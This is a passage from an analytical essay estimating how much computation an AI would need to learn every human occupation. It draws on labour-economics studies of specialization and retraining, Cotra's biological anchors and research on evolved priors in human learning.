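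6,000,000 × 160 hours ÷ 105,000 hours ≈ 9,100 upbringings

That is 4 orders of magnitude more than the computation used to make the learner, and far more than the 70-fold total for teaching 900 occupations separately. But each firm's share is only 0.15% of an upbringing, and the AI could do useful work while it learned. Davidson's definition also allows up to a year for workplace arrangements. So it seems more reasonable to count most of this computation as part of using the AI than as part of the effective FLOP gap.

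Workers may not cooperate with recording. Cullen and colleagues showed some survey respondents a video explaining that employers could use workplace data to train AI, and showed the others a similar video without that explanation. Among people who had useful information in personal messages or AI chats, those who saw the explanation were about 6% less willing to share it with their employer. They were also more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or avoid documenting their work. These are survey answers, and people might behave differently with their own employer.

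Even willing workers may provide less useful training data than they used to. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the best customer-support agents followed the AI assistant's suggestions more often as time went on. Their future chats may therefore contain fewer of the original solutions that made their earlier chats worth copying.

### Missing data and missing computation

Forethought distinguishes three types of data shortage: too few examples of a kind the developer already has (quantity), examples that show the right skill at too low a standard (quality), and data that leaves out a skill or piece of knowledge altogether (coverage). Its examples of missing coverage include operating factory machines, and building a financial model step by step when the existing data contains only finished models.

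Most of the problems that tacit knowledge causes for AI come from gaps in training data. The support assistant offered no suggestions on topics for which it had too little data, and a faster computer would not have changed that. In principle, a developer could find out whether a skill is limited by computation or data by training longer on the same recordings, then adding new recordings without adding computation, and seeing which change improves the skill.

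Learning a job can take a long time but little computation. Suppose an AI has to shadow a firm's only specialist in some task for a year, or 2,000 working hours. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the earlier guess for the brain, learning from those hours would take 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Even if the AI needed a hundred times as much computation per hour as a person, it would use less than 1% of the computation in such a run, but the developer would still have to wait a year.

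When training data covers too little of this knowledge, the effective FLOP gap widens only if developers make up for it with simulated practice, as with a surgeon's slow feedback. Data and effective compute can't be separated perfectly. Ho notes that some of what researchers measure as better algorithms may really be better data, so new recordings could appear in the figures as growth in effective compute.

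Forethought's main uncertainty about collecting the data is whether companies will hand it over. A company whose advantage lies in its unwritten methods has good reason to refuse if its competitors could also use the resulting AI. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices, or to train a separate version of the AI for the sole use of the company that supplies the data. It guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year after AI had automated AI research and produced a much better learner. This guess depends heavily on companies and their employees agreeing to such deals.

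Exclusive deals would also increase the computation. If 1,000 firms in an industry each insisted on a private version of the AI, the developer would have to train many of the same skills 1,000 times instead of once on pooled data.

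## Whether one person could learn any job, and why people specialize

The calculation that teaching 900 occupations takes about 70 times the computation of the upbringing assumes that one learner can master all of them. Every occupation has competent people in it, but that doesn't show that each worker could do each job. Workers choose jobs that suit them, employers choose among the applicants, and people who struggle in training often leave.

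### How people end up in different occupations

The economist A. D. Roy argued in 1951 that people go into the occupation where their own mix of abilities earns them the most. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, use a simple version of this idea. They treat every job as a combination of analytical and manual tasks. A worker's natural fit for a job then depends on b, the weight of the analytical tasks in it:

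fit = b × analytical ability + (1 − b) × manual ability

Suppose b is 0.9 for an accountant and 0.1 for a baker. Someone with an analytical ability of 8 and a manual ability of 3 scores 7.5 as an accountant and 3.5 as a baker. Someone with these abilities reversed scores 3.5 as an accountant and 7.5 as a baker. If both choose their own jobs, an observer sees a good accountant and a good baker, and can't tell how either would have done in the other's job.

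Health, age and interest also affect which jobs people do. About one man in twelve has trouble telling some colors apart, which rules out certain jobs in aviation and on the railways. The US government rarely hires new air traffic controllers over 30. Many people could learn to draw blood but would never want to.

It is almost certainly false that any person could learn any job. Differences in mental ability limit what some people can learn with a reasonable amount of training. The US armed forces train recruits for a wide range of jobs, but they don't accept anyone who scores below the tenth percentile on their entrance test.

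The argument can still hold despite this, because it requires only one person who could have learned any job at eighteen. Many physical limits also don't matter, since Davidson's scale counts only the brain's part of the work. Whether such a person exists depends on how often a very able person would be unable to learn a job. Suppose the chance of being able to learn any given occupation is 99%, independently of the others. The chance of being able to learn all 900 is then 0.99^900, or about one in 8,500, so many such people would be alive today. If the chance for each occupation is 95%, the chance of being able to learn them all is about one in 10^20, and probably no such person has ever lived.

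The chances are far from independent, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This makes a very broad learner much more likely than these figures imply, but a working life is too short for anyone to demonstrate such breadth.

### What happens when people change occupation

Studies of people who change occupation come closest to testing this. In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) estimated that five years in an occupation are associated with 12% to 20% higher pay, other things being equal. After they accounted for time in the occupation, time with the same employer or in the same industry made relatively little difference. In an earlier version, Manovskii and Kambourov (2004) used a long-running survey of American families and estimated the gain from ten years in an occupation at 19% or more.

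On these figures, a newcomer earns 83% to 89% as much as someone with five years' experience. If pay reflects output, new workers in a typical occupation produce most of what they will produce five years later. However, the comparison leaves out most formal training, since a newly hired accountant, for example, has already qualified. Some of the gain may also arise because people who suit an occupation are more likely to stay in it.

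Gathmann and Schönberg measured how far skills carry over from one occupation to another. They followed more than 100,000 German workers through social security records from 1975 to 2001. They also used surveys of 30,000 employees to find out which tasks each occupation involved, and calculated the distance between any two occupations from those tasks. Bakers and cooks were very close, while the longest possible move in their data was from banker to unskilled construction worker.

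In their model, the share of task skill that a worker can take to a new job is:

share carried over = 1 − |b in the old job − b in the new job|

A worker who moves from a job where b is 0.75 to one where it is 0.5 keeps 75%. Gathmann and Schönberg assumed this rule and then checked whether wages and job changes fitted it. People did tend to move to similar occupations, and the more experience they had, the more similar the new occupation was. People who had lost their jobs took a 12% pay cut if they found work in a similar occupation, and almost three times that if they had to move to a very different one. In the published version, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) attribute up to 52% of wage growth to these partly portable skills.

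These results are good evidence that skills transfer between neighboring occupations, and they suggest that the no-transfer total of 70 is too high for people. They are much weaker evidence of transfer between distant occupations. A banker who becomes a construction laborer earns a laborer's wage whether or not any banking skill helps on a building site, so a worker who keeps two thirds of their pay hasn't necessarily kept two thirds of their skill.

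A large pay cut after losing a job doesn't show that the worker failed to learn a new one. Poletaev and Robinson's *Human capital specificity* compared American jobs by their mix of four basic skills. Displaced workers' pay losses were more closely associated with a change in that mix than with a change of industry or job title. Workers whose mix changed usually ended up in jobs that required much less skill. They might have been able to learn another skilled occupation if someone had paid for the training.

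### Retraining displaced workers

The United States did pay to retrain some workers who had lost their jobs because of imports. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which also offered them extended unemployment benefits, began in 1962 and lapsed in 2022, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026).

The two most informative evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance had conflicting results. The official one, which D'Amico and Schochet (2012) summarize in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, compared participants with similar unemployed workers who were not eligible. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used differences among the government investigators who decided which groups of workers qualified. Some investigators approved far more applications than others, and the Labor Department assigned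 cases to them almost at random, so similar workers had different chances of getting help. Hyman linked these decisions to earnings records for about 300,000 workers.

| | D'Amico and Schochet | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Similar unemployed workers who were not eligible | Similar workers whose cases went to stricter investigators |
| Length of follow-up | 4 years | 10 years |
| Effect on earnings | In the fourth year, between $3,300 lower and about equal | About $50,000 higher in total over ten years |
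| Later trend | Participants had nearly caught up after falling behind during training | The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year |

Hyman's design deals better with hidden differences between the groups. The official evaluation was also unluckily timed, because many trainees finished their courses during the recession of 2007 to 2009, while the comparison group had more often returned to work before it. Four years may also be too short to see the benefit of courses that could last more than two.

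But Hyman's result is only a modest success for retraining. Only about a third of the extra earnings came from higher wages, and the rest from working more. The gains faded only in states where training was short, which Hyman takes as a sign that workers had learned skills that soon became obsolete. Hyman estimated that the extra earnings amounted to a return of between 0% and 9.1% a year on the program's cost. Other programs have had similarly modest effects. Hyman cites a review of 97 evaluations of job training, which found that training often seemed ineffective at first but had positive effects after a few years.

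In the official evaluation, only 37% of the people who took TAA-funded training found work in the field they had trained for. This is weak evidence against the claim that one person could learn any job, because the figure reflects a shortage of jobs as well as failure to learn. The claim is also about an exceptional eighteen-year-old, while the participants were ordinary mid-career adults who were older and less educated than other job seekers, and many had spent a long time with one employer.

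Another part of TAA raised earnings without retraining. Workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could receive part of the lost pay in cash. Leibenluft describes a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive that compared workers on either side of the age limit. It found that the payments raised earnings by $18,000 over four years. At least some of these workers could already do other jobs but lacked a reason to accept one.

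Together, the studies show that many adults can move into related work at a moderate cost. They don't settle whether one person could have learned every occupation, because displaced workers move into only a few occupations and mostly choose which ones.

### Two explanations of specialization

Even if one person could learn any job, nearly everyone sticks to one or two. One possible reason is limited capacity. Learning medicine might use up room needed for law, or the two might interfere with each other, so that a doctor who studied law would learn it slowly or become a worse doctor. Another possible reason is economic. People might be able to learn many trades, but doing so might not be worth the time.

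In *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983), Sherwin Rosen made the economic case for specializing. Training is a fixed cost, so it pays better the more a worker uses the skill. A career of 45 years at 2,000 hours a year lasts 90,000 hours. If learning a trade takes 8,000 hours, someone who learns one has 82,000 hours left to practise it, or about six minutes of training for every hour of work. Someone who learns five spends 40,000 hours in training and has 50,000 left, or 48 minutes of training for every hour of work. Both earn the same for an hour's work if they can only do one job at a time. Even people with identical abilities would therefore do better to pick different trades and buy each other's services.

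Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, an argument they had first published two years earlier, turned this into a model. They assume that all workers start out identical. Making a product takes a large number of tasks, which a team of n workers divides equally. Each worker splits their time between learning their tasks and doing them. With the best split, output per worker is:

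y = A × H^g × n^t

H is general knowledge, A is a constant, g measures how much general knowledge helps, and t measures how much productivity rises with the time spent learning a task. If t is 0.2, workers in a team of ten each produce 58% more than someone who does every task alone, because each has a tenth as many tasks to learn and can spend longer learning each one.

Larger teams are also harder to run because members may shirk, misunderstand one another or hold out for a bigger share. Becker and Murphy therefore subtract a coordination cost that grows with team size, n. The best team size is the one at which the gain from adding another specialist equals the added cost. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why most pediatricians don't specialize in one childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out.

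In this model, people specialize even though every worker could have learned every task equally well. So specialization alone is not evidence against premise 1.

The two explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | If capacity is the limit | If economics is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone learns a second trade while practising the first as much as before | The first skill gets worse, or the second takes unusually long | The second takes about the normal time and the first doesn't suffer |
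| Training for a second trade gets cheaper | Few people take it up | More people learn both |
| A town is too small to keep a specialist busy | People who combine trades do each of them badly | People combine trades with little loss beyond having less practice |

An experiment on the situation in the table's top row would be the best test. Researchers would have to hold practice in the first trade constant, because a surgeon who goes to law school may get worse at surgery just by operating less. Wage records can't separate that effect from any effect of learning law.

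The limited evidence mostly favors an economic explanation for specialization, at least for small numbers of trades. Becker and Murphy point out that joint degrees in law and economics are more common than joint degrees in medicine and economics, and that a law degree takes much less investment than a medical one. Adam Smith observed that farmers in remote parts of the Scottish Highlands had to be their own butchers, bakers and brewers. Becker and Murphy also report that probably no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American doctors when they wrote. Medical knowledge grew enormously over that period, while brains hardly changed.

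*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, innovators must either study for longer or specialize more and rely more on teams. Either a lack of time or a limit on how much one brain can hold could explain this. We don't know whether a person's fiftieth occupation would be harder to learn than their second, because nobody has lived long enough to test it.

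For an AI, the difference between the explanations matters mainly when a developer wants every skill in one system. If learning accountancy simply doesn't help with nursing, the developer needs enough compute to train both skills separately, as in the 70-fold total. If learning accountancy makes the system worse at nursing, the developer needs a bigger network or separate copies.

### The claim that human intelligence is specialized

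A more radical objection is that people were never general learners. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution prepared people for a narrow range of tasks, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever. He seems good at chess only in comparison with other people, because he is hopeless against a good chess program, and such programs are not especially hard to write.

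Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this line of argument in 2025. They accused its supporters of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would have to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. They said that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable, which makes it general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

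Both sides can be right because they are talking about different sets of tasks. Whether someone could learn accountancy in four years has little to do with what a brain could learn with unlimited memory. It also doesn't matter that Carlsen loses to a computer, because Davidson's 100% mark only requires AI to match human professionals.

#### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which Blake Richards used to argue against the idea of a single system for every task. David Wolpert proved the best-known versions in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready.

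For example, suppose ten patients each either have a disease or don't, and a learning algorithm is given the answers for eight and must predict the other two. There are 1,024 possible patterns of answers. Whatever the eight known answers are, the remaining two can be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, and each occurs equally often across all the patterns. So every algorithm, including one that guesses at random, gets one of the two right on average. An algorithm that predicts similar results for similar patients does better than this on patterns that fit that assumption, but it does worse on others, which cancels out the gain.

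A learner must make assumptions about the world, which is a fair objection to any promise of an AI that can learn literally anything.

But the theorems give every pattern equal weight, and in the real world some patterns are more common than others. Similar patients usually have similar results. Arithmetic works the same way in a hospital as in a bank, and customers and patients both get annoyed when they have to wait. A learner whose assumptions fit these regularities could do well in every occupation and do worse only on problems that don't come up in practice. The theorems also don't show how much better a specialist would be at a given job, or how much computation a specialist would save.

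Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a learner divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This is true, but 900 occupations is a finite number, and tasks with something in common can share the energy.

Their stronger point is about negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same parameters or pull them in opposite directions. They give AlphaFold as an example of what a system can achieve by concentrating on one scientific problem, and doubt that an AI that also folded laundry would predict protein structures as well. They accept that a large system might do both well by sending each task to a different specialized part of its network. The developer would then still have one system, and the question would be how much compute it takes to train the parts.

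The goal they propose, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is close to premise 3. They define it as intelligence capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of learning useful tasks that people can't do at all. They would measure progress by how quickly an AI learns new skills. An AI of this kind could learn every occupation, whether or not anyone called it general. They don't estimate how much computation building one would take.

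### Jobs that people designed for people

The natural reply to Goldfeder and colleagues is that the argument only needs generality across the jobs people do. This is a much easier standard, because people shaped those jobs to suit themselves. Before electronic computers, for instance, organisations employed rooms full of human "computers". Nobody could do the calculations in one go, so mathematicians broke them into additions and subtractions that a clerk could do reliably. Work that people couldn't do, however it was organised, never became an occupation.

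With this reply, premise 1 holds, but it is weaker evidence that people have broad abilities. If employers only create jobs that people can learn, people will be able to learn every job, however narrow their abilities are. People would look like very poor learners in an economy whose jobs relied on echolocation.

It may also be little help to an AI with different strengths. Such an AI might learn tax law in an afternoon and still have trouble noticing that a patient is frightened or that a floorboard is about to give way. Human jobs have many requirements like these, which job descriptions leave out because nearly every applicant meets them. An AI that learned as well as people when averaged across all areas, but much worse in a few of them, would not satisfy premise 3.

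A few awkward occupations could dominate the total. In the earlier formula, suppose k, the AI's relative inefficiency at learning a job, is 1 for 800 occupations and 100 for the other 100:

total ÷ upbringing = 1 + (800 × 0.076) + (100 × 100 × 0.076) ≈ 820

That is 2.9 OOMs, compared with 1.8 if k is 1 throughout, and the 100 awkward occupations account for more than nine tenths of the total. The AI's weaknesses matter much more here than its strengths. Even if learning the other 800 occupations added nothing to the total, it would still be about 760.

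Employers can redesign jobs for AI, as they once did for people, by giving it the parts it learns easily and leaving the rest to human workers. This would make AI useful sooner, but the difficult parts would still count towards Davidson's 100% mark.

### Copying and merging

Copying a trained AI changes Rosen's calculation. A human accountant has to make up for the time spent training within one career. If a developer trains one AI for 8,000 hours and runs 10,000 copies for 2,000 hours each, the copies work for 20 million hours in total. That is about 1.4 seconds of training per hour of work, compared with six minutes for a person with one trade. With so little training per hour of work, it makes sense to teach an AI skills that it will rarely use.

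In Becker and Murphy's model, workers gain from specializing because each has only their own time for learning. If one copy of an AI could share what it learned with every other copy, each copy could have all the skills of a large team and avoid most of the work of coordinating one. But copies that belong to one developer have less reason than human colleagues to shirk or bargain with each other, which would make it easier to divide work finely among them. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

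Sutskever expects AI companies to specialize anyway. In the interview with Patel, he predicted that one company might lead in litigation and others in different complicated fields, because getting there would take a great deal of computation and experience, and rivals wouldn't want to repeat the work. Patel objected that the first company with a humanlike learner could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that events would go differently. He didn't explain what would stop the company, though a large enough lead in experience might.

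Sutskever also expects diminishing returns from copies that think alike. This matters more for research, where a team benefits from different ideas, than for bookkeeping.

Any developer can already copy an AI by duplicating a file, but merging what separate copies have learned into one mind would require something new. Patel argues that merging should be physically possible because human learners and digital computers both exist. This is a reason to think merging could work, but it doesn't show how to do it.

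A developer could try to combine the copies' skills by averaging their parameters, which would take almost no computation. Researchers have had some success with this when the networks began as the same model and learned similar tasks. But changes that encode different skills can interfere with each other, and success with a few related tasks is weak evidence that averaging would work for 900 occupations. The developer could instead keep the copies separate and send each piece of work to the right one. This avoids interference, but a job that needs both law and medicine would have to pass between two copies, and neither would have learned everything the job requires.

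The most conventional way to merge the copies is to save everything they experienced and train one model on all of it. This is unproven at this scale, because the model might forget some skills as it learned others, and copies in different workplaces might have learned contradictory lessons. The argument doesn't depend on merging, since the 70-fold total already allows a separate copy for each occupation. If a single model could learn everything in one pass through the saved experience, merging would roughly double that total, adding 0.3 OOMs. If it needed ten passes to keep every skill, the total would reach about 755 times the upbringing, or 2.9 OOMs.

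## How much of human learning ability is inherited

The comparison between job training and upbringing starts at birth, but hundreds of millions of years of evolution have already shaped a newborn's brain. A skeptic can therefore object that people learn jobs with little computation only because of the inborn prior that evolution supplies, meaning the structure, biases and learning signals that a brain has before any experience. An AI developer has to find a substitute for this prior.

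### Finding a learner and using one

Let F stand for the computation needed to find the design of a general learner. As before, C is the computation that turns the design into the equivalent of an eighteen-year-old, and c is the computation for learning each of N occupations:

total = F + C + N × c

The developer spends F once. Even a large F doesn't increase the compute needed to add a job to a finished learner, which is the subject of premise 4. But if F is large, it would be wrong to conclude from a human childhood that a general learner takes little compute to create.

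Premise 4 is harder to defend if evolution also gave people abilities suited to particular kinds of work. People may learn plumbing quickly because they inherit much of what it takes to see, grip and balance. An AI without that inheritance might learn accountancy as fast as a person does but need a hundred times more practice than a person to learn plumbing.

How F affects the effective FLOP gap depends on how developers find the design. If researchers work it out through small experiments, it counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. If they have to evolve it inside an enormous training run, all the compute used in that run counts.

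### Estimates from a lifetime and from evolution

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) contains two estimates that roughly match this distinction. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The lifetime estimate counts what one brain does between birth and a person's most productive years:

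10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years. Cotra counted all the time up to age 32, including sleep, so the result is higher than the earlier figure for eighteen years of waking life.

The evolution estimate counts what all the nervous systems of our ancestors did. Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the typical ancestor was tiny and did about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

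10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

| | Lifetime | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 32 years | About 600 million years |
| Computation per second | 10^15 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Total | 10^24 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
| Cotra's median for training AI, if this is the right comparison | 10^27 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
| Probability she gave it | 5% | About 10% |

Cotra used these two totals, which differ by 17 orders of magnitude, as reference points to adjust from, not as forecasts. She put most of her probability on hypotheses between them, including several based on scaling up neural networks, with medians from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Both ends of Davidson's best-guess gap, 10^32 and 10^36 FLOP, fall in that range.

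Cotra raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed far more data than a person. She still doubted the resulting estimate, because companies could have afforded such a training run and would have profited hugely if it had worked. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes replied that nobody can use a learning algorithm before it is discovered. He estimated that if the brain ran an algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and researchers came to understand it, there would be a chance of more than about 25% that training could cost less than $10 million. Byrnes did not fully hold these assumptions.

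Byrnes also expected a direct implementation to need less computation than the brain estimate. For example, 30 neurons might together produce a regular rhythm. Simulating all 30 takes many operations, but a programmer could get the same rhythm with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. If Byrnes is right, C could be below 10^24 FLOP, but that would not help us estimate F, the compute needed to discover the algorithm.

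The evolution figure probably overstates F. Animal populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival depended heavily on luck, so it was a noisy test of a brain's design. DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Evolution, at 10^25 FLOP per second, used that much every hundredth of a second. Gradient descent, which adjusts every number in a network in the direction that reduces the network's errors, is evidently much more efficient than natural selection for some tasks. On the other hand, Cotra left out evolution before neurons and the computation needed to simulate the animals' DNA. She gave a 10% chance that AI would need more computation than the evolution hypothesis predicts.

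### The case for a large inborn prior

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that AI researchers have overrated learning. He points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

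Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that shapes the brain's wiring over generations, and learning as an inner loop that adjusts it during one life. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, so comparing it with a child's learning alone is misleading. Evolution often supplies a framework that learning fills in. For instance, babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

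Most of Zador's examples are animals that must function almost from birth. He acknowledges that people are an exception, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Their long childhood suggests that they have to learn more of what other animals inherit, though they could also need that time to make use of a rich set of inherited abilities.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), the disguised video game experiment discussed in the dispute over learner drivers, also measured how much different kinds of prior knowledge help. In the game, the player collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers made several versions with the same layout but hid or changed different cues in each. They recruited 120 new people for each version and gave them no instructions.

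| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | About 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background that hides which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the main visual cues hidden | 20 minutes |

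The researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 for the version with all the main visual cues hidden because so many players gave up. The average for that version may therefore understate how hard it was.

To check that the altered games weren't just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program, rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations, on smaller versions of them. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its network design relies on that similarity.

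In another small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million in both cases. People were about 1,300 times as efficient with the familiar pictures and still about 600 times as efficient with the unfamiliar ones. Their remaining advantage could come from knowledge that the unfamiliar pictures didn't hide, such as how falling works, or from a better way of learning.

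The experiment also doesn't separate inherited knowledge from what people learned in childhood, such as that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that babies have a basic notion of objects by two months, but can't reliably tell a walkable step from a cliff until about eighteen months. In their experiment, the knowledge that appears earliest in life was also the most useful. This is consistent with inborn knowledge playing an important role, although babies learn a good deal in two months.

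Researchers can also test the importance of priors by giving them to a machine. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called EMPA that was given concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. EMPA used these concepts to form theories of how a game worked. It then planned actions that would test a theory, such as touching a kind of object it hadn't touched before, or that would win the game.

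Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, using this measure:

learning efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ actions taken)

EMPA's learning efficiency was between a tenth of and ten times that of people on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning program that starts without EMPA's built-in concepts, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. EMPA failed badly on many games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random exploration. The concepts helped partly because EMPA used them to choose what to try.

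This is strong evidence that the right starting concepts can make a learner far more efficient. It is weaker evidence that those concepts are hard to find, because a few researchers wrote EMPA's by hand. However, EMPA had an unusually easy problem. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. It also built its theories in the same language that programmers had used to write the games. That language allows at least 3.6 × 10^37 games with ten kinds of object, but about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of that many. Nobody has a comparable language for describing work in hospitals or on building sites.

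### Old skills and recent ones

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever proposed a way to separate inherited skill from general learning ability. He argued that if our ancestors needed a skill for millions of years, such as vision, hearing or movement, evolution may have built in a prior for it. If people also learn quickly and reliably in a field that barely existed until recently, such as mathematics or coding, they probably have a better method of learning.

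Vision may partly explain why teenagers learn to drive so fast. Sutskever recalled being excited about cars at five, and thinks he could already recognize them well enough to drive. Five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety, so Sutskever thinks evolution could explain this ability too.

Sutskever's argument is good evidence against an inborn prior specifically for coding, but weaker evidence against older priors that happen to help with it. In Marcel Just's research, people understood equations partly with brain systems they also use for sentences. Mathematicians and programmers have also chosen notations that suit human minds, and many people still find mathematics and programming hard to learn.

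This objection weakens the argument about occupations less than it first seems to. If an ability that evolved long ago helps people learn programming, accountancy and law, then it transfers widely, and a developer needs to reproduce it only once. But people also inherit a general ability to learn, and Sutskever's examples of what evolution supplied don't show how much computation evolution took to find these abilities.

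### What a small genome can contain

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that evolution can't be the human equivalent of pre-training, because the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes and frontier models at terabytes. The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, since it has 3 billion DNA letters at 2 bits each.

Zador's calculation for the brain gives the same result. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, so it takes 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. Listing all 10^14 connections would take:

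10^14 × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, so the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) notes that evolution can also duplicate and reuse genetic programs that already work.

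Patel thinks evolution more likely found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings such as how fast a network changes as it learns. A loss function measures how badly the network is doing, which determines what it learns to do better. If so, people still acquire the equivalent of trained parameters during their lives.

The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it could still encode a lot of innate ability. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the connections of a much larger one, then measured how well the large network performed before any training of its own.

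| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A random guess would be right 10% of the time. A small set of rules can therefore encode a lot of skill, at least for tasks as simple as these. But on the photograph task, the compressed networks started ahead of ordinary ones and learned no faster. The digit network's inheritance slightly slowed it down when learning to recognize clothing. Shuvaev and colleagues had more success when they passed on only the early layers of the photograph network to one that learned house numbers. These results are stronger evidence for inherited skill than for an inherited ability to learn anything.

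A short design can also be hard to find. A 40-bit code takes up only 5 bytes, but someone guessing at random would need about 550 billion tries on average to find it. Similarly, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that human drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity may take little space in the genome, but that evolution tested them over hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as one trial.

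Cotra's genome hypothesis, to which she gave a probability of 10%, shows how large such a search could be. It assumes that developers must find a learner with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Each trial lasts about five years of the AI's experience, or 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, because the test is how well the AI learns over a long period. With one trial for each number and an AI that uses 10^16 FLOP per second, the search takes:

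7.5 × 10^8 × 1.6 × 10^8 × 10^16 ≈ 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP

That is about a billion times the lifetime estimate, even though the design would fit on a memory stick. So Patel's argument puts a limit on how much information evolution could have built into the brain, but it can't show that F is small.

Developers may be able to avoid much of this search by working out useful parts themselves. Researchers gave Agent57, a game-playing program, a simple form of curiosity by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a set. Sutskever thinks human emotions may also be simple enough to map out. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and still spoke well and solved puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever infers that emotions help people judge how well they are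 doing long before they see the final result. The critic agrees that researchers might rediscover simple drives such as curiosity, but expects that recovering the more specialized ones will take computation.

### Rewired ferrets and readers of braille

If the same brain tissue could learn any kind of task, a developer might need to find only one learning algorithm. The best-known evidence comes from surgery on newborn animals. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how researchers destroyed one of the usual targets of nerve fibers from the eye and cut the pathway that carries sound signals. Fibers from the eye then grew into the brain's relay station for hearing.

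Researchers rewired ferrets' brains so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex then developed patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell lights from sounds. When researchers destroyed the rewired cortex, the ferrets largely lost the ability to detect light through that pathway but could still detect sound.

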